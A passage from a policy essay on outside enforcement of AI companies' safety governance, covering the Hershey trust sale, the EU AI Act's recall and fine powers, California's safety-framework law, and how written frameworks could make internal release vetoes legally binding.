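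Outside enforcers have their own interests, too. In 2002 the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company and supports a school for poor children tried to sell the company. Amid local fears for jobs, Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block the sale. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking it destroyed about $2.7 billion of Hershey's value, much of which belonged to the trust. The attorney general's intervention pleased voters but probably hurt the children the trust was meant to support.

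This is a fair warning, but it doesn't justify leaving companies to police themselves. A regulator under political pressure and trustees under financial pressure are likely to make different mistakes, so having both gives the public some protection when one fails.

Some outside enforcement now exists. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model in the European market and, from August 2026, fine its provider up to 3% of annual worldwide revenue. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. The Commission's power to withdraw a model is the nearest thing to an outside release veto, but companies don't need its approval before launching each model, and it can't keep a model off the American market.

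Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a tiny sum for these companies, and the law doesn't let the state stop a launch. Illinois will also require audits from 2028. If Anthropic launches models at last summer's pace, it could release more than a dozen before then. State attorneys general can also enforce OpenAI's agreements and bring cases under broader laws.

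California's law could make an internal veto harder to ignore. The frameworks it requires must cover how a company governs its safety work, and a company that breaks its published framework breaks the law. If OpenAI wrote into its framework that no major model may launch over the Committee's objection, the state could take action against the company if managers launched one anyway. Anthropic could do the same with the trustees' right to approve Risk Reports. Either company could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days.
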